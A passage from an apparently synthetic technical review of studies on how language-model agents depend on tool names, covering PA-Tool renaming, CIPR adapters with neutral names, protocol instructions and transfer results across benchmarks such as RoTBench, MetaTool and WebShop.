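The idea is that a model repeatedly proposes names similar to those common in its pretraining data. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained four models on a set of tool schemas, and the counts for these tools rose as training continued.

Renaming raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of choosing the right tool from 58.1% to 68.6% on RoTBench's undamaged tool list. The other three small models gained about 6 or 7 points. On another benchmark, MetaTool, Llama made 80% fewer calls to tools that don't exist. However, the counting step adds little, since simply taking the most common proposal gave 66.7% on RoTBench.

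Fine-tuning Llama on about 2,500 MetaTool examples raised its RoTBench score to 61.0%. Combining fine-tuning with PA-Tool's renaming of the tools raised it to 65.7%, which was still lower than the score from renaming alone. This comparison favours PA-Tool because the fine-tuning used tools from a different benchmark. But even on MetaTool, the fine-tuned model did better than the original model with renamed tools on only one of four tasks.

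PA-Tool takes little work because a developer has to generate the names only once for each model. Names generated for one model often help another. On one MetaTool task, Llama gained 8.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B's names and 8.9 with its own.

But the benefits are smaller for whole tasks. Llama's success rate on the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models also gain less on average, since they invent tool names less often. PA-Tool doesn't change tool descriptions, so a misleading description is likely to produce a misleading name. The model still depends on names as much as before, and a developer who adds a tool has to generate a new name for it.

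### Translating names at run time

PA-Tool needs an adapter to translate the model's calls back to the real names. An adapter can also show the model neutral names, as CIPR's does. Running an adapter adds almost no overhead, and sometimes the adapter provides most of the benefit.

AgentLM-7B is a smaller relative of the AgentLM model whose WebShop score collapsed in the PIPE experiments. It scored 78.9 on WebShop when the actions were named "search" and "click", but 5.5 when they were named "find" and "press". With an adapter that used neutral names, it scored 75.7 without further training. Tajdini and colleagues then trained it to behave consistently across names, using its own original behaviour as the target. After training, it scored 81.0 with the adapter and 76.0 with "find" and "press" without the adapter, so the training made the model itself less dependent on its old names.

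Misleading names are a harder problem. When the researchers swapped the names of the two WebShop actions, the model scored zero both before and after this training. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar weakness on BFCL after CIPR. When the request was for a cheap or fast tool, it chose the right tool and filled in the arguments in 60.5% of cases with neutral names, but in only 28.7% with the original names, compared with 29.6% for ordinary ToolRL. A familiar name on the wrong tool could still mislead the model after CIPR, so it still needed an adapter to hide that name.

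Hiding useful names hurts performance. Neutral names lowered ToolRL's average score on Qwen3.5-4B's changed items by three points, and they would probably do more harm where tools have poor descriptions. An adapter that only changes names also can't help a model follow an unfamiliar protocol.

A sentence of instructions in the prompt can help with some protocols. Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-4B how to use each schema, for example to look up a tool's arguments before calling it. This raised success by 45 points with schema discovery and 28 points with merged tools, while reinforcement learning on seven schemas raised it by 68 and 43. On transactions, the instructions added only six points and reinforcement learning added 34. A developer with one awkward interface and no training budget could reasonably try adding such a sentence first.

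### Comparing the claims of transfer

The studies reach different conclusions about transfer partly because they hold out different things.

| Training | Main models | New at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function masking | Qwen2-1.5B | Another benchmark's tools | Better with more masking |
| ToolRL-DR without misleading examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Misleading information about tools | 4.2 points above ToolRL |
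| Supervised, seven schema changes | Qwen3-4B | New ways of splitting and merging tools | 2.4 points below the untrained model |
| CIPR | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B | Typing errors, duplicate tools, cost and speed notes | 15.5 and 4.3 points above ToolRL, including the effect of neutral names |

In the tests of ToolRL-DR and CIPR, the model mostly has to choose the right tool despite a distraction and then call it in the usual way. A general habit of reading descriptions can help with many distractions. The new schemas in Liu and colleagues' study also change how the model must write its calls, and careful reading may not be enough if the model has never practised that structure. Training may therefore transfer to new distractions but not to new structures. No study has tested this by training one model with each method and testing all the resulting models on the same new changes.

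Some of the held-out changes are also closer to the training than others. CIPR's training includes degraded copies of tools, which resemble the duplicate tools in its test, but never rewards a preference for cheaper or faster tools. The cost and speed changes are therefore better evidence of transfer than the duplicates.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with four billion parameters or fewer. Tajdini and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with CIPR, and it scored 80.4% on the changed items, about the same as the smaller model. They didn't train a ToolRL version at that size, so we don't know how much CIPR helped. Larger models may gain less from practice with protocols, since the Qwen3.5 models that Liu and colleagues tested already handled transactions and schema discovery well. They may still benefit from practice with misleading names, because the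 performance drops on AgentRobustBench did not shrink reliably with model size.
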